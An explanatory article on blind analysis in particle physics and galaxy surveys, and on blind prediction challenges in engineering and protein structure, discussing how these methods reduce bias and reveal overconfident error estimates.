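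Each analysis group also added its own software offset. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes the steps of the reveal. Every group first finished its cross-checks and error estimates. The groups then adopted a common offset and compared results. They removed that offset and learned the clock's rate only after the collaboration had decided to publish. For the first result, two leading members opened an envelope containing the rate during a teleconference on 25 February 2021, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Game Changer*.

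*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports the final result, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. When the groups moved to the common offset, comparing their results exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the average. Fixing these problems changed the two results by a few parts per billion.

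The same work turned up larger errors in results the collaboration had already published. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes three corrections, one of which fixed a sign error. Together they shifted the first published result by 50 parts per billion and the second by 98, nearly half of the second result's error bar. Blinding did not prevent these mistakes, but it limited how the team could respond to them. The team settled the corrections before it unblinded the last and largest set of data, so the physicists could see how each correction changed the old results but not whether it moved them towards the new one.

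In 2021 the recommended prediction lay well below the measured value. A prediction published in 2025, based on a different method of calculation, is higher and agrees with the experiment. Over the same period, the measured average moved only about a twentieth as far as the prediction. If the team had steered its first result towards the 2021 prediction, it would have moved that result away from the value theorists now recommend.

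### Altering or withholding data

When a measurement depends on counting events, physicists can hide the answer by changing the number of events in the data by an unknown amount. A fixed offset would not work, because anyone with the data could count the events.

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada used a blind analysis in its second measurement of neutrinos from the Sun. Neutrinos passing through its tank of heavy water sometimes knock a neutron loose, and the experiment counts these neutrons. Cosmic rays also free neutrons, so the analysis normally discards everything recorded in the 20 seconds after a cosmic-ray muon passes through. The blind analysis kept the data from a short window within those 20 seconds. The collaboration did not know when the window began or how long it lasted, so it did not know how many extra neutrons it was counting.

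Adding events still leaves a clue, because the real count cannot be higher than the visible one. If the visible count seemed too low, analysts might search harder for reasons the detector had missed neutrons than for reasons it had overcounted them. The observatory therefore also removed a secret share of all events, between 20% and 40%. It restored the original data and repeated the fits shortly before publication.

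A team can also develop its analysis on a known fraction of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest, like the holdouts described earlier. LIGO, the US gravitational-wave observatory, tuned one of its searches on 10% of the data and left that part out of the final result. This protects against cuts that happen to suit chance fluctuations in the sample, but a team can still steer a measurement towards an expected value because the sample already shows roughly what the answer will be. Klein and Roodman recommend discarding the sample if it exceeds about 30% of the data.

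#### Secret false signals

The LUX experiment searched for dark matter with a tank of liquid xenon a mile underground. Its physicists needed to see every event to understand the few stray particles that got through the shielding, so they could not hide the part of the data where a dark matter signal would appear. Instead, colleagues who were not working on the analysis added fake events that looked like dark matter, a practice known as *salting*, and revealed which ones were fake once the analysis was complete. Analysts who wanted to discard an unwelcome event or celebrate a promising one had to consider that it might be fake.

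In September 2010, LIGO tested its whole organisation by having a few authorised people secretly move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing gravitational wave. Their colleagues found the signal, analysed it for about six months and prepared a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011 they opened an envelope and learned that the signal was fake. The exercise showed that the collaboration could detect and analyse such a signal, five years before it announced its first real one.

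| Technique | Best suited to | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden signal box | Rare decays with a known signature | Unexpected events in the box stay unseen until the end |
| Hidden offset | A single precise number | Graphs may reveal the answer |
| Events secretly added or removed | Counts and rates | The added events must look like real ones |
| Analysis developed on a fraction of the data | Searches where the signal could be anywhere | Hides only chance fluctuations in the rest of the data |
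| False signals | Searches that need all the data | Analysts spend time on fake events |

### Before and after the reveal

At BaBar, analysts had to ask a working group for permission to unblind. Harrison lists what they presented for a rare decay: how they had chosen the cuts, how many background events they expected in the box, what share of real decays would survive the cuts, how sensitive the search was, and how large the systematic errors might be. The collaboration had reservations about blind analysis at first, but it became standard, and Roodman says it was often part of internal review. For a prominent result, members sometimes gathered in a public terminal area for an "unblinding party" and watched someone run the final piece of code.

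In the strongest arrangements, someone with no part in the analysis holds the hidden value. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes a Japanese experiment in which a program generates and encrypts the offset. The team gives the encrypted file to someone outside the collaboration and gets it back when the analysis is finished. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), the muon g−2 collaboration also required a unanimous decision before it asked for the clock's rate.

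Physicists disagree about whether a team may change or withhold its result after unblinding. A veteran of the Brookhaven muon experiment wrote in APS Physics that you can then "neither retract nor revise your answer". But Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result the team knows is wrong merely because the analysis was blind.

Suppose a team forgets to include a routine cut, opens its box, and finds four events that are obviously background. Klein and Roodman allow two responses. The team can keep the four events and report a weaker limit, or it can apply the missing cut and work out how this affects the statistics. Ideally, it decides which to do in advance. Either way, the paper should say which selections the team made after unblinding, and the team may not adjust a cut to include or exclude a particular event. Registered reports treat unplanned analyses in much the same way.

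### Whether blinding changes results

Most of the evidence that blinding changes results comes from individual cases. In 1984 the Crystal Ball collaboration reported a new particle, the zeta, with a mass of 8.322 gigaelectronvolts. The signal was a peak in photon energies that appeared after the physicists had applied a long list of cuts, some of which they called "tuning" cuts. Harrison says they chose the cuts while looking at the data. Removing one cut, on the angle between the photon and other particles, made the peak disappear. The collaboration later analysed a second batch of data blind and found no particle.

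This is the closest Harrison comes to comparing an open analysis with a blind one, but the second analysis was not only blind but also used new data. If the peak was a chance fluctuation that the cuts had exaggerated, an open analysis that applied the old cuts to the new data would probably not have found it either.

In another of Harrison's cases, a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported in the mid-1960s that the peak from a particle called the A2 was split in two. Theorists spent several years trying to explain the split, which later experiments did not find. In 1971 the group's spokesman disclosed that it had discarded whole runs of data that did not show the split, blaming running conditions for its absence. A blind analysis would have prevented this, because the people choosing the runs would not have known which ones showed the split. The case shows that open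 analysis can go badly wrong, but not how often it does.

Neither Harrison nor Klein and Roodman cite a controlled comparison of blind and open analysis. Researchers could run one by simulating data with a known true value, telling every team that earlier experiments had found a different value, and randomly assigning half the teams to work blind. If the open teams' answers were closer to the false value than the blind teams' answers, the difference would measure the bias that blinding removes. The 120-team experiment in the previous section also assigned blinding at random, but it counted departures from plans, not errors in the answer.

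### Objections to blinding

Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, considers blinding expensive and thinks the bias it is meant to prevent may not exist. He observes that the large jumps in the historical measurements in Klein and Roodman's review coincide with large improvements in accuracy. This suggests to him that new techniques produced the new values, rather than a reduction in physicists' bias. His is a fair reading of the data, which Klein and Roodman themselves consider inconclusive. They argue for blinding more because nobody can estimate the bias and because large, expensive experiments are hard to repeat.

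Golub also argues that the Irvine gravity group published an analysis "known to be wrong" because it had been done blind. The group did publish its original blind result after finding ways to improve the analysis, and it published the improved version later. But a measurement that can be improved is not necessarily wrong, and publishing both versions let readers see how much the answer changed after the reveal. Golub's criticism would apply to a group that published only the first version.

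His argument is stronger for KTeV. The team had to drop the random sign early because it could not fully evaluate its systematic errors without knowing which way each one moved the result, so part of the blinding was incompatible with doing the measurement well. The team kept the offset, though, so the physicists still did not know the value.

Most broadly, Golub argues that blinding postpones judgement without eliminating it. Klein and Roodman discuss what to do if a box contains more events than expected but the events do not look like the signal. Golub replies that the team must then fall back on its preconceptions of the signal. That is true, although some experiments reduce the problem by using a fit that assigns each event a probability of being signal, with a formula chosen beforehand. Blinding also confines most of the remaining judgement to the period after the reveal, where a paper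 can report it.

A hidden box can also conceal a discovery. The physicist Burton Richter told Klein and Roodman about his team's search for a rare pion decay. An earlier experiment had suggested that it occurred in less than one in a million decays, so the team concentrated on reducing background. Then Richter heard that CERN had found the decay at about a hundred times that rate. The signal had been visible in his own data from the first day. Richter said the earlier limit had misled his team and did not mention a blinding rule, although Golub presents the case as a failure of blinding. A strict box could cause the same delay. Klein and Roodman propose letting the team explore a small part of the data fully, which would have revealed a signal that large.

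#### When the background is poorly understood

Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, argues that the traditional method fails when the data are more precise than physicists' understanding of the background. Suppose a box contains about a million background events, and theory predicts that number only to within 2%, so the prediction could be off by 20,000. A new particle that added 5,000 events would far exceed the random variation of about 1,000 (the square root of a million), but a team that opened the box and found 5,000 extra events could not tell whether they came from a particle or from an error in the prediction. The team would have to investigate with the data in full view, which would lose most of the benefit of blinding.

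Some searches at the Large Hadron Collider are in this position. Chekanov estimates that physicists understand the main background in searches involving pairs of particle jets to within a few percent, but these searches look for effects of less than a few parts in a thousand. He adds that the team doing the analysis often also processes the raw data, so it can easily see the hidden region, on purpose or by accident. After an unexpected result, a team that doubts its error estimates may also choose larger ones, which makes the disagreement with theory look smaller. This favours the conventional answer, a bias that blinding is supposed to prevent.

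For these searches, Chekanov would let physicists look at the data directly, using standard selection rules set by groups not involved in the search, and then check any surprising result extensively. He also wants papers to state what kind of blinding the team used. He points out that physicists found the gluon, the W boson and the top quark without traditional blinding, and that traditional blinding has led to no unexpected discovery beyond the standard theory in recent decades. The second point is weak, because there may have been no such discovery to make. Chekanov also concedes that the false discoveries prevented by blinding are hard to count, since teams seldom publish them.

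Defenders of blinding accept much of this. Klein and Roodman say that a hidden box cannot work when nobody knows the new particle's mass, and that dividing the data is the only method they describe that is readily usable in that case. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) recommends partial blinding, in which the team tunes its analysis on a small subset of the data to reduce the chance of a big surprise when it opens the box. Chekanov's own proposal keeps one element of blind analysis, since people with no stake in the search choose the selection rules before anyone looks for a signal.

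## Blinding in large galaxy surveys

Cosmologists took up blind analysis later than particle physicists. Muir, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments*, trace its first use in cosmology to 2006, when a team studying exploding stars added unknown offsets to its main results. Large galaxy surveys now use it too. They record millions of galaxies to estimate a few numbers that describe the universe as a whole:

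- Ωm is the share of the universe's energy density that is matter, about 0.3. Nearly all the rest is *dark energy*, the name for whatever is speeding up the universe's expansion.
- S8 measures how clumped the matter is.
- w describes how dark energy behaves. If w is −1, the density of dark energy stays the same as the universe expands.

Every survey team knows roughly what it is expected to find. The standard model of cosmology sets w at −1. Physicists can also use the model to calculate today's S8 from the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, and they get about 0.84. Galaxy surveys have tended to find slightly lower values. A team may hope to match the established figure or to contradict it, since a firm contradiction could be evidence of new physics. Muir and colleagues say a team has to decide whether to accept each earlier result as true, and so be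 able to build it into the analysis, or to test it, which requires guarding against the team's own expectations.

### Dark energy values that agree too well

Croft and Dailey (2011), in *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, looked at 637 values of 12 cosmological parameters published between 1990 and 2010. They took results from WMAP, a satellite that mapped the microwave background, as the correct answers. Before 2000, published error bars were too small by a factor of about two. Later error bars were about right overall, but the values for dark energy's share of the universe were suspiciously accurate. Of the 28 most recent dark energy values, all published since 2003, only two were more than one error bar from the WMAP result, when about nine would be expected if the error bars were right.

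If the 28 values were independent, chance would produce two or fewer such outliers only 0.2% of the time. But the values came from about 11 groups, and some probably shared data or used WMAP's results as an input. Among 11 independent values, chance would produce at most one outlier about 9% of the time. Cautious teams may also have made their error bars too wide. Croft and Dailey cannot separate these explanations from bias and suggest more blind analysis as a precaution.

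Until the mid-1990s, published values of the Hubble constant, the universe's present rate of expansion, fell into two groups, one nearer 50 km/s/Mpc and one nearer 100. Overly wide error bars cannot explain this older dispute, because the two groups' error bars mostly did not overlap and often excluded the value near 70 that Croft and Dailey treat as correct. Schaefer, who studied the distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud, recalls that researchers in every camp kept reporting tightly clustered results. Researchers within each camp may also have shared methods, so their expectations may not fully explain the clustering.

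### Where to hide the answer

A survey team turns images into a catalogue of galaxies, the catalogue into summary statistics, and the statistics into parameters. A typical summary statistic is a *correlation function*, which can measure how much more often two galaxies appear a given distance apart on the sky than they would if scattered at random. The team can hide the answer at any of these stages.

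| Stage | What the team alters | Choices it protects | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Galaxies' shapes or distances | How to measure galaxies and which to keep | One alteration may not suit several kinds of measurement |
| Summary statistics | The correlation functions | Which statistics to trust and how to model them | People working on the catalogue see unaltered data |
| Parameters | The final numbers | The last checks on the fit | Easy to undo by accident |

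In *Catalog-level blinding on the bispectrum for DESI-like galaxy surveys* (2024), Novell-Masot, Gil-Marín and colleagues note that the earlier in the analysis a team blinds, the harder it generally is to unblind by accident. If software only shifts the final parameters, as with a hidden offset in particle physics, anyone who forgets to run it sees the true answer. Muir and colleagues point out that an analyst can also guess the answer by plotting a theoretical curve over the measured statistics.

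A good scheme has to change the answer without hiding mistakes. Particle physicists can often test their methods on events outside a hidden box, but galaxy surveys have no such separate region, because all the data bear on the answer. Cosmologists instead check whether different parts of the data agree, and a careless alteration would make good data look faulty. Muir and colleagues' solution is to alter each statistic by the amount that theory predicts for a secret change in the universe:

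hidden value = measured value + (prediction for the secret universe − prediction for a reference universe)

Suppose statistic A is 10 times the clumpiness of matter, and statistic B is 4 times its square. The true clumpiness is 0.78, the reference value is 0.80 and the secret value is 0.84. From the reference value to the secret value, A rises by 0.40 and B by 0.26, so the software adds those amounts to the measured A and B.

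| Data | Clumpiness according to A | Clumpiness according to B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound data | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0 |
| Sound data, blinded | 0.820 | 0.821 | 0.001 |
| B too low by 0.2 because of a mistake | 0.780 | 0.747 | 0.033 |
| Same mistake, blinded | 0.820 | 0.790 | 0.030 |

The analysts can see the mistake in B without learning the true clumpiness. If the software had added 0.40 to both statistics, B would have implied 0.84, and even the data without the mistake would have seemed inconsistent. The method is approximate and works best when the reference universe is close to the real one.

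### The Dark Energy Survey's final data

The Dark Energy Survey photographed about an eighth of the sky from Chile between 2013 and 2019. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) analysed all six years of data using *weak lensing*, the slight distortion in the apparent shapes of galaxies when matter in front of them bends their light. The team combined three statistics: how the shapes of 140 million distant galaxies line up with one another, how 9 million "lens" galaxies cluster, and how matter around the lens galaxies distorts the shapes of galaxies behind them.

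The team removed three layers of blinding in turn:

1. *Catalogue.* Software rescaled all the galaxy shapes by a secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1. This could change S8 by up to roughly 10%, more than six times the final error bar. Before removing the factor, the team had to show, for example, that the measured distortions were unrelated to blurring by the telescope and the atmosphere.
2. *Summary statistics.* Software shifted the correlation functions using Muir and colleagues' method. The team settled its models and passed another set of tests before restoring the true values.
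3. *Parameters.* The team fitted its model to the true statistics without displaying the resulting parameters. It then tested whether the model described the data and whether the three statistics agreed.

Most of the tests in the last stage calculated what share of the data sets predicted by the fitted model would be less probable than the real one, a number similar to a p-value. The team required this share to be at least 0.01. It exempted one of the 12 tests because simulations had shown that even faultless data could fail it. The real data failed four of the other 11.

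| Failed test | All data | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The standard model fits all three statistics | 0.006 | 0.059 |
| The model fits when w can differ from −1 | 0.007 | 0.060 |
| Distortions around lens galaxies agree with the other two statistics | 0.000 | 0.053 |
| Alignments of distant galaxies agree with the other two statistics | 0.004 | 0.049 |

The team had sorted its lens galaxies into six slices by distance, and the trouble seemed to come from the second-nearest slice, where the best fit required distances at the edge of what the calibration allowed. The team reviewed most of its analysis and ran three rounds of blind fits. Tripling the uncertainty allowed in those distances, and in a related setting for another slice, raised the overall result only to 0.01. An older way of describing distance errors gave 0.007. Known inaccuracies in the error estimates were too small to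 matter.

Abbott and colleagues never found the cause. They suspect that it involves estimating distances from galaxies' colours, which has long been difficult in that range. They dropped the slice, which contained about 15% of the lens galaxies. All 11 tests then passed, and the team revealed the parameters. S8 was 0.789 ± 0.012, which is 2.6 standard errors below the value from the microwave background.

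Because S8 was hidden, the team could not choose a remedy based on how it changed the result. After the reveal, the team put the slice back and found that leaving it out had mattered little. S8 hardly changed, and Ωm moved by about 0.4 of an error bar.

Blinding did not catch a coding error, which the team found after submitting the paper. The error had given parallel runs of the software slightly different settings. It shifted the estimates by less than 0.02 of an error bar, so the team disclosed the mistake and kept its original figures.

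### Blinding the catalogue at DESI

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) measures galaxies' *redshifts*, which show how much the expansion of the universe has stretched their light and so indicate their distances. Sound waves in the early universe made pairs of galaxies slightly more likely to be one particular distance apart. Cosmologists use that distance as a ruler, and its apparent length at different redshifts shows how the universe has expanded.

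In *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme for the DESI 2024 analysis* (2024), Andrade, Mena-Fernández and colleagues describe how the DESI collaboration blinded its first main data release. The galaxies' positions on the sky were already known from earlier images, so the software changed only their redshifts and statistical weights. It converted each redshift into a distance using a secret model of dark energy, then converted it back using the standard model. It also adjusted redshifts according to the density of each galaxy's surroundings, to imitate a different growth rate of cosmic structure.

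The team limited the change in the ruler's apparent length to 3% and the change in the growth rate to 10%, roughly the precision of measurements before DESI. It then picked the secret description at random from a list of 1,000.

Andrade and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated surveys, for which they knew the right answer. They blinded 25 simulated catalogues in the same way and confirmed that the ruler's position moved while the overall strength of clustering stayed about the same. They also blinded one of the catalogues in 16 different ways. For one sample of galaxies, the measured length of the ruler changed by the expected amount to within 1.2%, about one error bar.

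The quality of the fits is less reassuring. In that sample, χ² per degree of freedom should be close to 1 and exceed 1.6 only about 1% of the time, but two of the 16 fits gave 1.85 and 2.38. Andrade and colleagues judged each fit against the scatter among the 16, which is a lenient standard because poor fits widen the scatter. All 16 catalogues came from the same simulated sky, so its quirks may partly explain the high values. But if blinding itself can worsen a fit, a team might waste time looking for a fault that isn't in the data.

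To test the scheme on real data, the team added a second layer of blinding, with known settings, to the already blinded catalogue. It could remove this layer at any time without revealing the true answer. The results shifted broadly as expected, and most alternative analyses agreed with the main one. Novell-Masot and colleagues tested the scheme on another 75 blinded simulations, adding a statistic based on triplets of galaxies, and found that it worked there too.

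### When related results are already public

A team working with data that has already been analysed may be able to hide only the final parameters. Abbott, Aguena and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results*, studied about 16,000 galaxy clusters from the survey's first three years. They used the same galaxy samples as an earlier lensing and clustering analysis whose results were public, much like social scientists returning to a familiar dataset. They fitted the true data, but software shifted the main parameters by random amounts of up to five standard errors before saving them.

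This was weak protection because the rules allowed the analysts to plot the true data with the best-fitting model, and Muir and colleagues warn that people can guess a hidden answer from such plots. If the shifts always went in the same direction, as the description implies, the displayed value also set a limit on the true one.

Several of the pass criteria were also loose. When the analysts compared two subsets of the data, they required only that the main results differ by less than three standard errors. They acknowledged that the requirements for some tests were hard to define and judged those results partly by eye. Most of the changes they tested made little difference. Every test passed, and the analysts changed nothing after unblinding.

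Their S8 was 0.864 ± 0.035, well above the 0.776 from the earlier Year 3 analysis. This is some evidence that they did not steer towards the survey's published value, although their result was close to the value from the cosmic microwave background, which they also knew.

### What a failed test can mean

A sound analysis that faces 11 independent tests with a pass mark of 0.01 will fail at least one by chance about 10% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the Year 6 failures, though, because one of the four values was zero to three decimal places. If the tests were well calibrated, the lowest of 11 values would be that small less than 1% of the time.

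The improvement after the team dropped the slice is weaker evidence that the remaining data were sound, because removing the worst-fitting data usually improves test results, whether the misfit came from a real fault or from bad luck. The survey's main Year 3 analysis had already dropped two of its six slices of lens galaxies because they fitted poorly.

The pass mark affected the outcome too. At 0.05, the Year 6 analysis would still have failed a test after the change, by 0.001. At 0.001, only one of the original four failures would have counted. The team chose 0.01 in advance, so it could not adjust the mark to suit the result, but it did not apply it rigidly. When it repeated the tests with a more flexible model of how galaxies trace matter, one still gave 0.004 without the slice, but the team described the miss as small and revealed the results.

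A failed test can also be a discovery, because two parts of the data should agree only if the model that links them is right. Muir and colleagues point out that astronomers discovered dark energy because nearby and distant exploding stars did not fit together in a model without it. A blind team that treated this mismatch as a fault in the data might have discarded half of it. The Year 6 team partly guarded against this by repeating its main test with w free to vary. The test still failed, so a simple change in dark energy does not explain the problem with the lens galaxies.

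## Blind prediction challenges in engineering: how far expert predictions spread

Blind analysis keeps a team from steering its own result, but the result still depends on one team's methods. In a blind prediction challenge, many teams work on the same problem and submit their predictions before the organisers release the measurements. The organisers may run the test before or after the deadline, as long as no team learns the outcome before submitting.

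Developers often adjust an engineering model's settings until it agrees with measurements they already have, then treat the agreement as validation. This is easier than predicting a result blind, and the settings may suit that one experiment but fail on the next. In 1973 the geotechnical engineer T. William Lambe classified predictions as type A if engineers made them before the event, type B if during it, and type C if afterwards. He advised suspicion of anyone who used type C predictions to prove that a method worked.

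### The wind turbine comparison of 2000

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory had tested its research turbine outdoors for more than ten years, but the wind there was never steady, so it was hard to link the forces on a blade to particular conditions. The laboratory could control the wind in NASA's wind tunnel, where it recorded data under more than 1,700 test conditions. Runs weeks apart gave almost identical data.

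The laboratory chose 20 of these conditions for the comparison. According to Simms and colleagues, the 30 experts used 19 modelling tools, ranging from quick engineering methods to full simulations of the airflow. The table shows the range of their predictions as a percentage of the measured value. In *stall*, the air no longer follows the surface of the blade, which makes the forces much harder to calculate.

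| Condition | Power | Bending force on the blade |
|---|---|---|
| Steady wind from straight ahead, no stall | 25% to 175% | 85% to 150% |
| Higher wind speeds, in stall | 30% to 275% | 60% to 125% |

The results in the first row surprised the modellers most, because they had expected those conditions to be easy. The highest power prediction was seven times the lowest. The modellers could not easily blame the measurements, which were often close to the average of their predictions.

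Some of the spread came from differences between the codes, and some from the people using them. The laboratory gave the experts several sets of wind tunnel data on the lift and drag of the turbine's blade section, and they had to choose one or decide how to combine them. The data came from tests of a fixed section in two-dimensional flow, so many of the models also needed a correction for the blade's rotation, which the experts chose themselves. The laboratory left these choices open because modellers face them in ordinary design work. The comparison therefore measured the uncertainty of a prediction as a client would receive it, but could not show how much of that uncertainty came from the software. Organisers could separate the effects of the code and the user by giving several experts the same code, or by having one expert run several codes.

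The detailed measurements also showed that some models got the total right only by luck. They predicted too much force on one part of the blade and too little on another, and the errors cancelled. A designer who relied on such a model would predict the power correctly but reinforce the wrong parts of the blade.

### Three attempts to predict how metal tears

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government engineering laboratory, has run three challenges on how metal parts break. In 2012 it asked 13 teams to predict how a small steel plate with a notch and three holes would tear when pulled. Nobody had tested this shape before. Sandia gave the teams four months and the results of standard strength tests on the same steel.

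Nearly all the teams' predictions of the force at which the first crack would form fell within the scatter of the experiments, but only a few teams accurately predicted how far the notch would have opened by then. The force was easier to predict because it hardly changed as the notch opened. For the second crack, seven teams got the force right and one got the opening right. That team matched all the individual numbers Sandia had asked for, but not the full curve of force against opening.

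The experiments had problems too, because the machine shop had made most of the plates slightly out of tolerance. The crack detoured through an extra hole in 12 of 16 tests and took a more direct path in the other four. It tended to detour when the metal along the detour was narrower than in the drawing, and the plate closest to the drawing broke along the direct path. A team that predicted the direct path may therefore have been right about the plate in the drawing but wrong about most of the plates Sandia tested. No team had allowed for variation in the plates' dimensions.

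In 2014, fourteen teams predicted how a titanium sheet would tear at two loading speeds. Four teams predicted the wrong path for the tear at one or both speeds. Up to the peak force, half the teams predicted the sheet's behaviour to within about 10% of the experimental range. Several of the others predicted too stiff a sheet because their models did not let it turn freely on the pins that held it.

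The third challenge, issued in 2017, used a 3D-printed steel bar with holes and internal cavities. Kramer, Boyce and colleagues (2019), in *The third Sandia fracture challenge*, describe 21 sets of predictions, all of which put the crack in the right place. They conclude that the teams generally predicted overall behaviour better than teams in the earlier challenges. The table uses the published forces to show where that holds, comparing each team's central prediction with the average measurement as the bar stretched and then began to fail.

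| Stretch | Measured force | Range of predictions, as a share of the measured force | Predictions within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 7.88 kN | 95% to 119% | 19 of 21 |
| 0.50 mm | 8.16 kN | 58% to 122% | 17 of 21 |
| 0.75 mm | 8.20 kN | 7% to 115% | 11 of 20 |
| 1.00 mm | 6.54 kN | 0.4% to 137% | 1 of 20 |

The teams predicted quite well how the bar would stretch, but they disagreed widely about when it would fail. The last row is a harsh test because the force drops quickly once the metal tears, so a small error in timing produces a large error in force. But engineers often need to know when failure will occur.

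### Better models, shared practice or easier problems

Kramer and colleagues credit the improvement partly to mature models and lessons from the earlier rounds. They also say the bar was an easier problem in some respects, because its loading was simple and it had only one way to break, whereas the earlier specimens had competing paths.

The easier problem probably explains much of the success with the crack's path. Seven of the 21 predictions came from a university class that was comparing three modelling approaches, and even those all got the path right. The loading was also too simple for the loading-pin mistake of 2014 to recur, so the third round did not test whether teams had learned from it. Shared practice may still have helped, since the two teams that did best over the whole test had both carefully calibrated detailed material models, as recommended after earlier rounds. Sandia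 could have separated the two explanations by asking some teams to also predict the new bar's behaviour with their 2012 methods.

A series of wind turbine tests at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim is more informative because the problems became harder. *Blind test comparison on the wake behind a yawed wind turbine* (Mühle, Schottler and colleagues, 2018) summarises five rounds. The first, in 2011, concerned a single turbine and its wake, the disturbed air behind it. Eight groups' predictions of turbulence in the wake differed by several orders of magnitude. Later rounds added a second turbine, moved it sideways and changed the incoming wind. In the fifth, in 2017, the organisers turned the turbine 30 degrees away from the wind. The teams predicted the turbulence well but still disagreed considerably about the performance of a second turbine in the wake.

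That improvement did not come from an easier problem, but it might have come from a change in who took part. Only four groups entered the fifth round, and all used highly detailed simulations that follow the larger swirls in the air, whereas the first round had included simpler methods. The main rotor was also the same as in earlier rounds, so modellers could have tuned their codes to published results. The organisers partly guarded against this by adding a turbine with a different rotor, whose performance the teams also predicted fairly well.

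The clearest record of progress comes from biology. Every two years since 1994, teams in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, have predicted the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Laboratories have already worked out these shapes, or are about to, but have not published them. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of a protein's building blocks that a team places close to their true positions. For the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. The AI company DeepMind achieved the 2018 and 2020 scores with successive versions of its AlphaFold system.

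Other teams predicted the same proteins in 2020 and scored far lower, so easier proteins cannot explain that year's jump. CASP also uses dozens of new proteins in each round, so one unusual case has little effect on the result. Sandia used one shape per round and changed the shape, the material and the questions each time, so its rounds are much harder to compare.

### What a single team's error bar leaves out

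In the third Sandia challenge, teams could give a range as well as a central prediction. One team predicted that the force at a stretch of 1.00 mm would be between 7.741 and 7.758 kilonewtons for the middle 60% of bars. The average measurement was 6.54, and the other teams' central predictions ran from 0.03 to 8.96. The team may have correctly calculated how the force would vary if its model were right, but its range did not account for the possibility that the model was wrong.

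Ten teams gave a complete range at that point. Five of the ranges overlapped the middle 60% of the measurements.

The second challenge gives a larger sample. The 14 teams made 84 predictions, covering three quantities at two loading speeds, and gave ranges for 69 of them. The organisers reported that 77% of the ranges missed the experimental results. That figure is too high, because it counts a range as a miss even when the central prediction fell within the experimental results. This happened for 17 central predictions, and another 16 ranges overlapped the results although their central predictions fell outside them. So at most 33 of the 69 ranges overlapped the results, and at least 36, or 52%, missed completely. This is still poor, since even a slight overlap counted as a success.

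In 1974, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added fill to an embankment on soft clay near Boston until the ground beneath it failed. Seven well-known engineers had predicted how much fill it would take, and each had given a range that they thought had an even chance of containing the answer. Hynes and Vanmarcke reported in 1976 that none of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been well judged and independent, all seven would miss less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷). They were not fully independent, because one unexpected property of the clay could have thrown off all seven predictions. Still, the result resembles the overconfidence in published error bars for physical constants.

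The spread between teams includes differences that a single team rarely considers, such as the choice of code, input data and simplifications. When one expert predicts seven times as much power as another, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of 2.6 (the square root of 7) or more, and this is known even before anyone takes a measurement. A client who hired only one of the 30 wind turbine experts would not have known how far the predictions differed.

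### Mistakes by the people running the models

Part of the spread comes from ordinary mistakes. In the second Sandia challenge, one team reported the force at a single point on the edge of its model instead of adding up the forces at all the points along that edge. The team noticed the error only after seeing the experimental results.

A British project on tidal turbines measured how much such mistakes affect the spread of predictions. Researchers towed a rotor 1.6 metres across through a long water tank and invited others to predict its thrust and power. *Tidal Turbine Benchmarking Project* (Wilden, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers 26 submissions from 12 groups. It reports the spread of the original blind predictions and the spread after teams corrected errors such as misreading the flow conditions or entering the wrong properties for the water. The figures below are standard deviations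 of predicted thrust in smooth flow, as percentages.

| Method | Original predictions | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 11.8% | 5.5% |
| Quick methods that treat each section of the blade separately | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Full simulations of the flow around the blades | 17.3% | 4.8% |

The full simulations initially had a much wider spread than the quick methods, but a narrower one after correction. Wilden and colleagues suggest that the quick methods are more mature and leave less room for mistakes. Each kind had fewer than ten submissions, so one bad error could have a large effect.

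Wilden and colleagues concentrate on the corrected results because they want to test the models, and typing errors don't reflect a model's physics. This is reasonable for choosing between methods, but the corrected results are no longer fully blind. A team whose prediction is far out also has more reason to look for a mistake than one whose prediction happens to be close. The original figures are a better guide to how far to trust an expert's prediction, because the predictions a client receives include any such mistakes.

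Even the original spread was much narrower than in the wind turbine comparison of 2000. Better models may be one reason, but the tidal organisers also calculated the blade section's lift and drag and gave the results to every team. Most of the teams that needed lift and drag data used these results, which removed much of the choice of data that had divided the wind turbine experts.

### When the teams agree

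A wide spread proves that many of the predictions are poor, but predictions that agree can be poor too, because teams trained in the same methods can make the same error. In the tidal project, the quick methods tended to predict too little power, and the full simulations tended to predict too much thrust. A designer who consulted several experts in the same method could mistake a shared bias for confirmation. The median of all the submissions was close to the measurements, partly because the biases of different methods cancelled out. In the second Sandia challenge, every team that got the sheet's initial stiffness badly wrong overestimated it, so averaging those teams' predictions would not have removed the error.

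There can also be fewer independent opinions than entries. Five entries in the wind turbine comparison used the same package to calculate the forces on the blades. The seven predictions from the university class in the third Sandia challenge were not fully independent either, because the students shared some information.

The teams that enter may not represent their field. Most are volunteers, and Simms and colleagues were surprised that so many experts took on so much work and risked public embarrassment. The laboratory published the predictions without names to reduce that risk. Experts who doubt their methods may stay away, which would make the field look better than it is. But volunteers also have less time than a paid design team, and the Sandia organisers thought this was one reason so few teams had properly studied their own uncertainty.

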